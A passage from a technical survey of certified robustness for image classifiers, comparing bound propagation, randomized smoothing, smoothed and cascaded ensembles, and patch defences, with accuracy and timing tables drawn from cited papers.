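The same table of training speeds shows that parameter counts can be poor predictors of training time. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, needed 10.5 minutes per round on the same kind of machine, and the largest LipNeXt took only 1.7 times as long. LipNeXt runs in a compact number format that BRONet's Fourier transforms do not support. BRONet also spends some of its training time converting weights, which a deployed network does not repeat. An operator choosing between the two therefore has to time both on the intended hardware.

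### Carrying bounds through the layers

Bound propagation also gives a certificate without sampling, and it works on networks with no built-in Lipschitz limit. It starts with the range of values that each pixel could take under attack and calculates the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the scores. If the top score stays above all the others throughout these ranges, the image has a certificate. The usual threat model limits how much each pixel value can change, rather than the ℓ2 size of the whole change.

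The simplest version, interval bounds, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Suppose two pixel values each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Neuron A adds them and neuron B subtracts the second from the first, so A lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and B between −0.2 and 0.2. If the gap between the top two scores is A − B − 0.7, its lower bound is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the proof fails because this is negative.

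Interval bounds don't account for A and B depending on the same pixels. A − B always equals twice the second pixel value, which is at least 0.8, so A always exceeds B. Linear bounds can prove this because they keep A and B as formulas in the pixel values. Where a ReLU's input could be on either side of zero, they enclose the ReLU between two straight lines, which loses some precision. They also require much more computation, since the program traces each layer's formulas back through the earlier layers.

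In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) timed both versions with a program called Scepter. For each architecture, Scepter works out once which neurons depend on which, then reuses the result for every image. With DeepPoly, a widely used form of linear bounds, Scepter was on average 5.7 times as fast as the established library auto_LiRPA. The times below are for computing the bounds on one A100 data-centre processor, whether or not the image is then certified. The neuron counts are not comparable with parameter counts.

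| Network and test set | Neurons | Largest change per value, in steps of 1/255 | Interval bounds, per image | DeepPoly, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4,852 | 1 | 0.03 ms | 0.12 ms |
| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.5 | 0.5 ms | 16 ms |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 558,080 | 0.26 | 79 ms | 8 s |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 967,680 | 0.26 | 117 ms | 45 s |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 2.9 million | 0.01 | 129 ms | 190 s |
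| VGG-16, ImageNet | 13.6 million | 0.02 | 2.4 s | 15 min |

Both convolutional networks are fast enough to certify every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera, at least on this processor and with images in batches. For ResNet18 and larger networks, even interval bounds take longer than the time between frames. DeepPoly can still be used to measure such a network before deployment, though 1,000 test images would take a little over two hours on ResNet18 and more than two days on ResNet50. None of the other DeepPoly programs that Singh and colleagues tested could complete ResNet50 or VGG-16.

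For these two networks, the tests allowed changes of only one or two hundredths of a step. Since image files normally store whole steps, a certificate this small does not rule out any attack on the file. The results show that the computation can finish on a network of this size, but not that it yields useful certificates.

A Lipschitz certificate can cover the same kind of attack if its radius is large enough. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one step is an ℓ2 change of 55/255. The LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters has a certified accuracy of 68.6% at a radius of 72/255, so it classifies at least that share of the test images correctly, and no such change can alter those answers.

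## Randomized smoothing, which certifies by many noisy passes

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over a network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, works with any network, including transformers. Lipschitz networks need special layers and still mislabel many unaltered ImageNet images.

### From votes to a radius

The program makes a noisy copy by adding to every colour value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The designer chooses σ before training. With σ = 0.5, a typical shift is about half the range from black to white.

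The smoothed classifier's label is the one the network would return most often over all possible noisy copies. Nobody can run them all, so Cohen and colleagues work from a sample:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and pick the most frequent label.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that label. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the label's true share of the vote, at 99.9% confidence.
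3. If p is above one half, return the label with the certified radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1%, 2 for 97.7% and 3 for 99.87%. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because reusing the first ones would make a label that won partly by luck seem more popular than it is. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the other votes go to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues found that this is usually close to the truth.

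The proof limits how far an attacker can shift the vote. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, but the old and new clouds overlap. The most vulnerable network separates the two labels by a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that network, the label's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, a change of 0.5 lowers the share from 97.7% to 84.1%, and 1.0 lowers it to 50%, a tie. No network can do worse, so the label is safe up to 1.0, the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone.

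A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same votes but hides more of the image. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 1.0. The network also has to train on noisy images. In the ImageNet tests of *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, a smoothed vision transformer labelled 56.5% of images correctly with this training and 0.4% without it.

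### How many votes a radius requires

A label can win every vote even if its true share is below 100%. If its true share is p, it wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on p is the value at which pⁿ = 0.001, so the largest radius that n votes can certify is σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)). With fewer than ten votes, the bound is below one half and no radius can be certified.

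The table applies this formula at σ = 0.5 and adds an image on which 98% of the votes agree.

| Votes | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 98% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.01 |

For the image with 98% agreement, 100 votes are enough to certify a radius of 0.5, but 10,000 are too few for a radius of 1.0. More votes reduce only the uncertainty about the true rate of agreement, so the radius for this image cannot exceed 1.03.

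The number of votes needed depends on the ratio of the radius to σ. Certifying a radius of 1.0 takes at least 40 votes at σ = 1.0, 301 at σ = 0.5 and about 218,000 at σ = 0.25. More noise therefore requires fewer passes but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37% to 33%, and clean accuracy from 57% to 44%. The bus barrier's 12 passes could certify a radius of at most 0.08 at σ = 0.5, even if every vote agreed and the operator used none of the passes to pick the label.

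Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of stating too large a radius. Hu and colleagues argue that this rules smoothing out where security is critical, and that reducing the risk takes many more passes. But when the votes are unanimous, cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the number of passes needed for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy changed little when they varied the permitted risk.

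The noise must also be unpredictable. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the system draws new noise for every image and that the attacker chooses the change without knowing it. An attacker who knew the noise could design a change that fools the classifier on those noisy copies, and the statistical guarantee would no longer apply.

### Predicting takes far fewer passes than certifying

A system that returns a label without a certificate only has to establish which label leads. If the votes from 100 copies are split between two labels, the leading label needs at least 67 votes for 99.9% confidence, and the system abstains if it has fewer. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues got the correct label for 65% of images with 100 passes, 68% with 1,000 and 69% with 10,000. Using only 100 passes lowers accuracy only slightly because the system would have mislabelled most of the images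 on which it then abstains.

An operator who measures certified accuracy beforehand can therefore run the live system with about 100 passes per image. However, an attacker can force abstentions with a change close to the certified radius, so the operator needs some margin. At σ = 0.5, if an image has a certified radius of 1.4, its predicted class still gets at least 78% of the vote after a change of 1.0, and 100 noisy copies then produce a prediction instead of an abstention more than 99% of the time.

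Certifying an image with 100,000 noisy copies is slow even on an A100, a data-centre processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 9.8 seconds per image for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds for the vision transformer on ImageNet, or about 0.1 and 1.2 milliseconds per pass. At the ResNet's speed, certifying the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set takes 27 hours. At the A100's rated maximum of 400 watts, one ImageNet certificate could use 49,000 joules, compared with the barrier's limit of 1 joule.

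### Stopping early without weakening the guarantee

Most images do not need 100,000 votes. If the operator only needs to know whether an image is certified at one radius, the program can stop as soon as the answer is clear. But it can't check the usual bound after every vote and stop when the bound looks good, because each check adds another chance of error.

*Staged sampling* solves this by fixing a few checkpoints in advance and dividing the permitted risk among them. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* uses stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh copies. After each stage, the program certifies the image if the lower bound on the vote share is high enough. It gives up if further votes are unlikely to help, judging by an upper bound, and otherwise moves on. Each stage has at most a 0.025% chance of wrongly certifying, which keeps the total risk to 0.1%.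 The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 to compensate for the stricter limit on each stage's risk.

At a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25, for example, the label needs a true share of 84.1%, and 96 of the first 100 votes are enough to certify it. In a CIFAR-10 test at these settings, 75% of images finished in the first stage and another 16% in the second. Images took about 4,900 passes on average, a twentieth of the usual number. With a network trained to label different noisy copies of an image consistently, the saving rose to a factor of 34. At a radius of 0.75, three times σ, the saving was only a factor of five to six, because 100 votes are then too few to certify any image, though they can still rule out a certificate.

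These savings are averages, which suit an archive, where throughput and energy matter most, but the slowest images take slightly more than 131,000 passes. A live system can abstain when time runs out, and abstaining never makes a certificate wrong. In the test at radius 0.25, three quarters of the images needed at most 200 passes, including the passes used to pick the label. At 0.1 milliseconds per pass, 200 passes take 20 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a 30-frame-per-second camera with small images and a data-centre processor.

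A *confidence sequence* gives a range for the true vote share after every vote, and with 99.9% probability all the ranges contain the true share at once. The program therefore needs no last stage. It can stop at any time, or continue past 100,000 votes if the answer is still unclear. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives two ways to construct a confidence sequence.

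One method updates the range only when the number of votes reaches a power of two. The update at 2ᵏ votes uses 1/(k(k+1)) of the permitted risk, or 1/110 at 1,024 votes (k = 10). These fractions never add up to more than 1, so the total risk stays within the permitted amount however long sampling continues. The other method treats each vote as a bet against a proposed vote share and rejects that share once the imaginary winnings reach 1,000 times the stake. Voráček proved that, up to a constant factor, no method with the same guarantee can decide with fewer votes.

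The betting version cut the time per image on the A100 from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of standard smoothing at every radius tested. At 1.2 milliseconds per pass, 24.9 seconds is still about 20,000 passes, so testing before deployment is faster, but live certification is still impractical on large images.

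Voráček also found a way to increase the certified radius a little without extra passes. The standard lower bound is slightly too conservative because vote counts are whole numbers, and a random adjustment corrects this. With 100 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5, the radius is then at least 0.75 and exceeds 0.77 half the time. However, repeating the calculation on the same votes can give a different radius.

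### Recertifying a modified network

Before deployment, engineers often compress a network by storing its weights as 8-bit numbers or by removing the smallest weights. The original network's certificates do not apply to the compressed one, and certifying it from scratch doubles the work. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how often the two networks disagree.

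The program stores the original network's votes and the random seeds that produced the noise. It then recreates some of the same noisy copies, runs only the compressed network on them and calculates an upper bound ζ on how often the two networks disagree. Since the compressed network can lose at most a share ζ of the votes, its certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ). The risks of error in p and ζ add up, so two bounds at 99.9% confidence give a certificate at 99.8%.

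This saves passes because the rate of a rare event takes fewer samples to estimate. Estimating a rate to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes 41,500 samples if the true rate is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%. With 8-bit weights, the average bound on disagreement was 0.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet, using only 1,000 noisy copies per image.

Subtracting even a small ζ from p reduces large radii considerably. At σ = 0.5, a ζ of 0.9% lowers the radius from 1.03 to 0.95 when p is 98%, but from 1.55 to 1.16 when p is 99.9%. Ugare and colleagues therefore sample the compressed network from scratch for images with p above about 99%.

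For 500 CIFAR-10 images and a 110-layer network with 8-bit weights, reusing stored votes cut certification time from 2.91 to 0.71 hours at the same average radius. On ImageNet, reuse was only 1.24 to 1.33 times as fast as certifying from scratch. Gains were also small at low noise levels, and for an ImageNet network with 20% of its weights removed, reuse was slower than certifying from scratch in two of three tests. Because the method needs stored votes for each image, it helps an operator compare compressed versions of a network on a fixed test set but doesn't help certify new images from a camera.

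### Accuracy compared with single-pass models

The extra passes improve certified accuracy by about 15 percentage points on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 single-pass models match or beat the original smoothing results. The smoothing figures below for radius 0.14 come from Zargarbashi and colleagues, and the rest come from Cohen and colleagues. The figures for LipNeXt, the best Lipschitz network, come from Hu and colleagues.

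| Test set | Radius | Classifier | Passes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.14 | Smoothed ResNet, σ = 0.5 | 2,000 | not reported | 56.1% |
| | 0.14 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| | 1.0 | Smoothed ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | 100,000 | 57% | 37% |
| | 1.0 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Smoothed ResNet-110, σ = 0.25 | 100,000 | 77% | 61% |
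| | 0.28 | LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 1 | 81.5% | 59.2% |
| | 0.28 | LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated training images | 1 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| | 0.50 | Smoothed ResNet-110, σ = 0.5 | 100,000 | 66% | 43% |
| | 0.42 | LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 1 | 81.5% | 45.9% |
| | 0.42 | LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated training images | 1 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

Unlike LipNeXt, the smoothed classifier covers both ImageNet radii with one network, though a radius of 0.14 requires less noise than σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%. Certified accuracy at radius 0.14 must lie between these two figures, so it may well exceed 56.1%.

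The published CIFAR-10 radii differ slightly between the two methods, which favours smoothing at 0.25 and LipNeXt at 0.42. Allowing for that, the smaller LipNeXt and the 2019 smoothing results are about level. The larger LipNeXt is well ahead, but it is a much bigger network trained on more data. Smoothing is also at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10 because small images tolerate less noise.

Better training also helps smoothing. With the consistency training mentioned above, a single smoothed network reached 66.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, ahead of the smaller LipNeXt. That test covered only 500 images, so the margin of error is about four points. At radius 1.0, the same kind of training raised certified accuracy from 22.0% to 36.0%. Hu and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt beyond radius 0.42, so the two methods can't be compared at 1.0.

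Newer smoothing methods have still higher reported accuracy. Hu and colleagues note that removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification improves results, although it adds computation to each pass. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists UCAN, another method, at 50.1% on ImageNet and 74.0% on CIFAR-10 for radius 1.0, with about the same running time as standard smoothing. UCAN uses stronger noise in some directions than in others, so it certifies an ellipsoid. Its figures are comparable with the others only if the stated radius is that of a ball fitting inside the ellipsoid, which an operator would need to check.

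Comparing the number of passes overstates the difference in computation, because the networks differ in size. If one pass of the largest LipNeXt takes as much arithmetic as 80 passes of ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, then 2,000 passes of ResNet-50 take 25 times as much arithmetic as one pass of LipNeXt, rather than 2,000 times.

A smoothed ResNet-50 could use only 80 passes per image, 10 to pick the label and 70 to estimate how often the model chooses it under noise. At σ = 0.5, 56 matching votes out of 70 certify a radius of 0.14. In the tests of Cohen and colleagues, 46% of ImageNet images had a correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.5, and nearly all of those would get at least 56 matching votes. Smoothing would therefore certify roughly 45% of images at radius 0.14, slightly more than LipNeXt with the same amount of arithmetic. Certifying a radius of 1.0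 with 70 votes requires stronger noise. A similar estimate at σ = 1.0 gives about 22%, roughly the same as LipNeXt.

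## Ensembles of separately trained networks

The radius a smoothed network can certify is limited by how often it predicts its top label under noise. Averaging several networks can raise that frequency, but classifying more noisy copies of the image cannot change it.

### Why averaging steadies the vote

Noise changes the gap between a network's score for the correct label and its highest score for any other label, so the gap varies from one noisy copy of an image to the next. The network misclassifies a copy when the gap is negative. If the gap is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the network classifies a fraction Φ(m/s) of the copies correctly. Ignoring the allowance for sampling error, smoothing then certifies a radius of σm/s, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, so halving s without changing m doubles the radius.

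Horváth and colleagues, whose *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* appeared at the ICLR conference in 2022, average the scores of k networks that differ only in the random seed used for training. The networks' errors under noise differ somewhat, so they partly cancel in the average. The variance of the gap shrinks to a fraction

(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

of its value for one network. Here ζ is the correlation between the fluctuations of two networks, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The same formula, with its own ζ, describes the luck of training, which can leave one network with an unusually small gap on a particular image.

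The table applies the formula to an image with m = s, assuming σ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.5.

| Networks | Variance of the gap, relative to one network | Share of votes | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 89.0% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 90.2% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 91.1% | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 91.9% | 0.70 |

The variance cannot fall below ζ, which is 0.5 here. Whatever the value of ζ, k networks achieve (k − 1)/k of the possible reduction, so small ensembles get most of the benefit. Three networks achieve two thirds of it and ten achieve 90%. If m is negative, averaging gives the wrong label even more of the votes.

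Horváth and colleagues fitted their model to 50 small networks. In their example, replacing one network with all 50 raised the expected radius by 191%, while giving the single network 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by 28%.

The smoothing proof applies unchanged to an average of networks, because it works for any function that turns an image into a label.

### Gains and costs of a smoothed ensemble

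Researchers often summarise smoothing results by the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. Horváth and colleagues report that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks raised this average by 5% to 21% over their best single network, reaching 1.11 on ImageNet. The table shows some of their results for ensembles of ten ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 and three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

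| Test set and σ | Training | Average radius, best member | Average radius, ensemble | Certified accuracy at 1.0, best member | Certified accuracy at 1.0, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Noise only | 0.535 | 0.648 | 22.0% | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Adversarial | 0.707 | 0.730 | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | Consistency | 0.806 | 0.868 | 42.2% | 44.6% |
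| ImageNet, 1.0 | Consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 35.0% | 37.2% |

The gain is largest for networks with the simplest training. Consistency training already trains a network to give noisy copies of an image the same label, so averaging has less fluctuation to remove. With adversarial training, the gain can fall well below the stated range. Ten adversarially trained networks raised the average radius by only 1.3% at σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

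Each test covered only 500 images, but random variation between training runs does not explain the gains. Horváth and colleagues also tested 50 small networks individually and then as ten ensembles of five. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 averaged 43.7% for the single networks and 51.0% for the ensembles, and the standard deviation between training runs was under one percentage point in both groups.

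Collecting n votes from k networks takes k × n passes, and the measured times grew roughly in proportion to k. On one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 30 seconds with one ResNet-110 and 297 seconds with ten. On two of these cards, an ImageNet image took 63 seconds with one ResNet-50 and 189 seconds with three.

Even when many passes are available, using them for more networks works better than using them for more votes. With a million passes and noise-only training, ten networks certified 29.8% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, while one network certified 22.4%. The single network did better only at radius 2.0, which is too large to certify with the ensemble's 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5.

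This reverses when few passes are available. Certifying a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5 requires 301 votes, which take 301 passes with one network but 903 with three. With only 301 passes, three networks can collect 100 votes, enough to certify a radius of at most 0.75.

### Running every member only when a few disagree

To save passes, Horváth and colleagues rank the members by their accuracy on noisy images set aside for this purpose. For each noisy copy, the program runs the best K members. If they agree on the label, it averages their scores and skips the rest. Otherwise it runs the whole ensemble.

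The rule does not weaken the certificate, because it gives each noisy copy one label by a fixed procedure, and smoothing certifies that procedure as a whole.

With ten consistency-trained ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10, setting K = 5 made certification 1.59 times as fast and left the average radius unchanged. With K = 2, certification was 3.25 times as fast, and the ensemble kept 81% of its advantage over one network. The first two networks agreed on 86% of the noisy copies, so the program ran about three networks per copy on average.

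For very large ensembles, training fewer networks works as well as applying the rule. With 50 ResNet-20 networks and K = 2, the rule took as much computation as running 7.7 networks on every copy and gave an average radius of 0.544. An ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks reached the same average radius with less than half the computation.

The consensus rule also works with staged sampling, which stops early on clear-cut images. At a radius of 0.25, the two together certified the ten-network ensemble 67 times as fast, in about 4.4 seconds per image, but staged sampling alone was just as fast. At a radius of 0.75, adding the consensus rule to staged sampling raised the speed-up from 5.8 to 10.1 times.

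With staged sampling, a single network took about 0.9 seconds per image at radius 0.25 and reached a certified accuracy of 66.0%. The ensemble reached 70.4%, a gain of 4.4 points, but still took five times as long.

### A comparison that makes ensembles look free

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, published in 2026, reports very different times for the ensemble method. It lists 120.3 seconds per ImageNet image for the ensemble and 123.5 seconds for standard smoothing with one network. The CIFAR-10 times are 9.2 and 9.8 seconds.

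If every member ran on every noisy copy on the same processor, the ensemble could not be faster than one equally large network. In the original experiments, three networks took three times as long as one, and ten took ten times as long.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the 2026 comparison gives the ensemble a certified accuracy of 60.1% at radius 0.25 and 29.5% at radius 1.0, close to the original ten-network ensemble's 60.4% and 29.8%. These accuracies make the later times harder to explain, because ten networks at 9.8 seconds each would take about 98 seconds, not 9.2.

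Running the members on separate processors could explain the latency, but the energy would still be ten times as high. Smaller members or fewer passes could also explain the latency. An operator planning a budget should use the original measurements, in which time grew in proportion to the number of networks.

### Several heads on one backbone

*On Multi-Head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) describes an ensemble that needs less computation because its members share most of the network. One backbone processes each noisy copy of the image once and passes the result to five small output networks, or heads. The program averages the heads' scores and then applies ordinary smoothing.

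| Design | Certification time per image |
|---|---|
| One network | 17.3 s |
| Five networks | 91.3 s |
| One backbone with five heads | 30.3 s |

If the total time is the sum of the backbone's time and each head's, the backbone takes about 14 seconds and each head a little over 3. A backbone with ten heads would then take about 47 seconds.

Heads that share a backbone also share its errors, which raises ζ and limits what averaging can achieve. Fang and colleagues counter this with a training penalty that pushes the heads' weights towards being orthogonal to one another. Each head also determines how heavily the next head weights each training image, starting with images whose labels hold up well under noise.

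The paper reports higher certified robustness than with separate networks and attributes the gain to the shared structure and the training method together. The design therefore requires training a new model from scratch, and adding heads to an existing network may not give the same gain. This design is the most attractive of the smoothed ensembles for a device with memory for only one backbone.

### CEAR

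CEAR (Sadig et al., 2026) smooths an ensemble of five networks and is designed to make them differ more from one another. A teacher network first labels the training images with probabilities instead of single classes. Each of the five networks then learns from a differently softened version of these probabilities, and its training noise varies by up to 50% above or below a base level.

CEAR has two ways to combine the five students' class probabilities. One is a weighted average that favours students with higher certified accuracy. The other is the geometric median, which is the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the five students' lists. The median limits the influence of one badly wrong student.

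On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the best version of CEAR reached 25% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 15% for a single network and 20% for an older weighted ensemble. That version used the geometric median but not varied training noise. Combining varied noise with the weighted average worked better at larger radii. At σ = 1.0 and radius 1.5, that combination certified 15% of images, compared with 6% for a single network.

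These gains are measured against a weak baseline. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, one ordinary ResNet-110 already certified 22.0% of images in the tests of Horváth and colleagues. Five of the much smaller ResNet-20 networks certified 27.4%, more than CEAR's five ResNet-110 networks.

Sadig and colleagues report a time of 33 seconds for one network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 162 to 171 seconds for CEAR, about five times as long, as expected for five networks. These cannot be times for full certification, because 33 seconds is only 3.3 milliseconds per image, far too short for 100,000 passes.

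CEAR is also meant to hide the gradients that attackers use. Attacks designed against one member at a time succeeded less often than attacks on a single smoothed network, but an attacker who knows all five members can target them together.

### Cascades can issue false certificates

Single-pass networks can also form ensembles. The obvious way to save time is a cascade, which runs the networks in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer. Easy images need only one network, and later networks may certify images that the earlier ones could not.

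*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certificate is correct. As a simplified example, suppose an image is a single number x and the required radius is 1.

- Network A answers "bus" below 0 and "car" above 0. It can certify its answer if x is at least 1 away from 0.
- Network B answers "bus" for every x below 10. It can certify this answer up to x = 9.

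At x = 0.5, A predicts "car" but cannot certify it, so the cascade moves on to B, which certifies "bus". At x = 1.2, A certifies "car", and the cascade returns "car". The two images are 0.7 apart, yet the cascade certifies a different label for each at a radius of 1.

B's certificate guarantees that B's answer will not change, but the cascade may still stop using B. At the bus barrier, an attacker could start with a car at x = 1.2, shift the image to x = 0.5 and receive a certified answer of "bus".

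The problem also occurs in real networks. Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 cascades that other researchers had published, each made of two to seven networks. The table shows four of these cascades.

| Test set | Size of attack | Certified accuracy, best member | Claimed certified accuracy, cascade | Accuracy under attack, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 per pixel value | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
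| Handwritten digits | ℓ2 radius 1.58 | 44.0% | 74.5% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per colour value | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 57.2% |

In seven of the 15 cascades, accuracy under attack fell below the certified accuracy of the best member alone. The CIFAR-10 cascades did better, but their accuracy was measured only against this attack, and a stronger one might lower it further.

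### Combination rules that are safe

Voting is safe if the program counts the certificates correctly. Mangal and colleagues run every member of the ensemble and return the label with the most votes. They certify that label only if its certified votes outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. The label then wins even if every uncertified member switches to the strongest rival, because certified members cannot change their answers within the radius.

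With three members and equal votes, two certificates for the same label are enough to certify the ensemble's prediction. In the example with A and B at x = 0.5, "bus" has one certified vote against one uncertified vote, so the ensemble correctly issues no certificate.

Whether voting raises certified accuracy depends on how the networks' successes overlap. Suppose each of three networks correctly certifies 50 of 100 images. If exactly two networks succeed on each of 75 images, the ensemble certifies those 75. If all three succeed on the same 25 images and each succeeds alone on 25 others, the ensemble certifies only 25. Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to improve certified accuracy by voting on realistic data.

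*Averaging the scores* is also safe if the program certifies the averaged network as a single model. An average of 1-Lipschitz networks is itself 1-Lipschitz, so the usual formula gives its certified radius.

Averaging helps most when the members agree on the label but have different runners-up. Suppose one network scores "bus" 1.0, "car" 0.7 and "truck" 0.1, and another scores them 1.0, 0.1 and 0.7. Each has a gap of 0.3 and a radius of 0.21. The averaged scores are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4, which doubles the gap to 0.6 and the radius to 0.42. If both networks have the same runner-up, the new radius is the average of the two old ones, so the better network alone would have certified a larger radius.

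### More members or one larger network

With randomized smoothing on small images, a few small networks together can achieve a larger average certified radius than one deep network. On CIFAR-10 with noise-only training, three ResNet-20 networks did so against one ResNet-110. Together they have 47% of its parameters, and they took 60% of its certification time in Horváth and colleagues' timings. With consistency training, matching the ResNet-110 took five ResNet-20 networks, which had the same running time as the ResNet-110.

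This comparison is weak evidence about larger networks in general, because a single ResNet-110 was hardly better than a single ResNet-20. At σ = 0.5 with noise-only training, their average radii were 0.535 and 0.534, respectively. A wider network or a different design might have gained more from the same computation as ResNet-110.

Improving the training method is worth trying before building an ensemble. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, one consistency-trained ResNet-110 certified 36.0% of CIFAR-10 images, while an ensemble of ten networks trained only with noise certified 29.8%. The single network took 3.3 hours to train, compared with about 17 hours for the ensemble, and it certified each image in a tenth of the time. At a radius of 0.25, however, the ensemble certified more images (60.4% against 54.8%).

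An operator who has a well-trained smoothed network and can run enough passes to certify the required radius can expect to gain a few points of accuracy by adding a second and third network. A larger network of the same kind is the better choice if it is clearly more accurate on noisy images, because it needs no more votes than a small one. Beyond about five members, further networks add little.

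For single-pass models, the case for a larger network is stronger. Quadrupling the size of LipNeXt raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 by two percentage points and its clean accuracy by 3.5. Four copies of the smaller model would need about as much arithmetic, but there would be no noise for averaging to cancel, so it would increase the certified radius only on images where the copies make different mistakes.

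## Certified defences against adversarial patches

Patch defences assume that the attacker changes only the part of the image covered by the patch, such as a sticker. If the patch covers 2% of the image, a certificate has to show that the other 98% is enough to determine the label. The ℓ2 certificates of single networks and ensembles do not apply to these attacks.

### Limiting what each feature sees

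An image network first computes features, which are numbers describing parts of the image, and then combines them into class scores. A feature's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. In most modern networks the receptive field is the whole image, so a single patch can corrupt every feature.

PatchGuard and similar defences use networks with small receptive fields. If the patch is p pixels wide, each receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, the patch can reach at most

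⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the fields are 17 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, which gives 26 × 26 = 676 features. A 32-pixel patch reaches at most 6 in each direction, or 36 in total. If every feature casts one vote for a class, the attacker controls at most 36 votes. Moving a vote from the leading class to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so a lead of more than 72 votes certifies the label. Counting votes takes almost no time, and the whole procedure needs one pass.

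Small receptive fields reduce accuracy, because a small region often doesn't show enough to identify an object. BagNet is a version of the ResNet-50 network with small receptive fields. Xiang and colleagues measured its clean accuracy on ImageNet as 67.3% with 17-pixel fields and 74.7% with 45-pixel fields, compared with 80.1% for ResNet-50. Wider fields also help the attacker, because the same patch reaches more features (100 of 529 with 45-pixel fields in the example above). BagNet takes about four times as much arithmetic as ResNet-50, because it computes features at more positions.

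### Voting over crops

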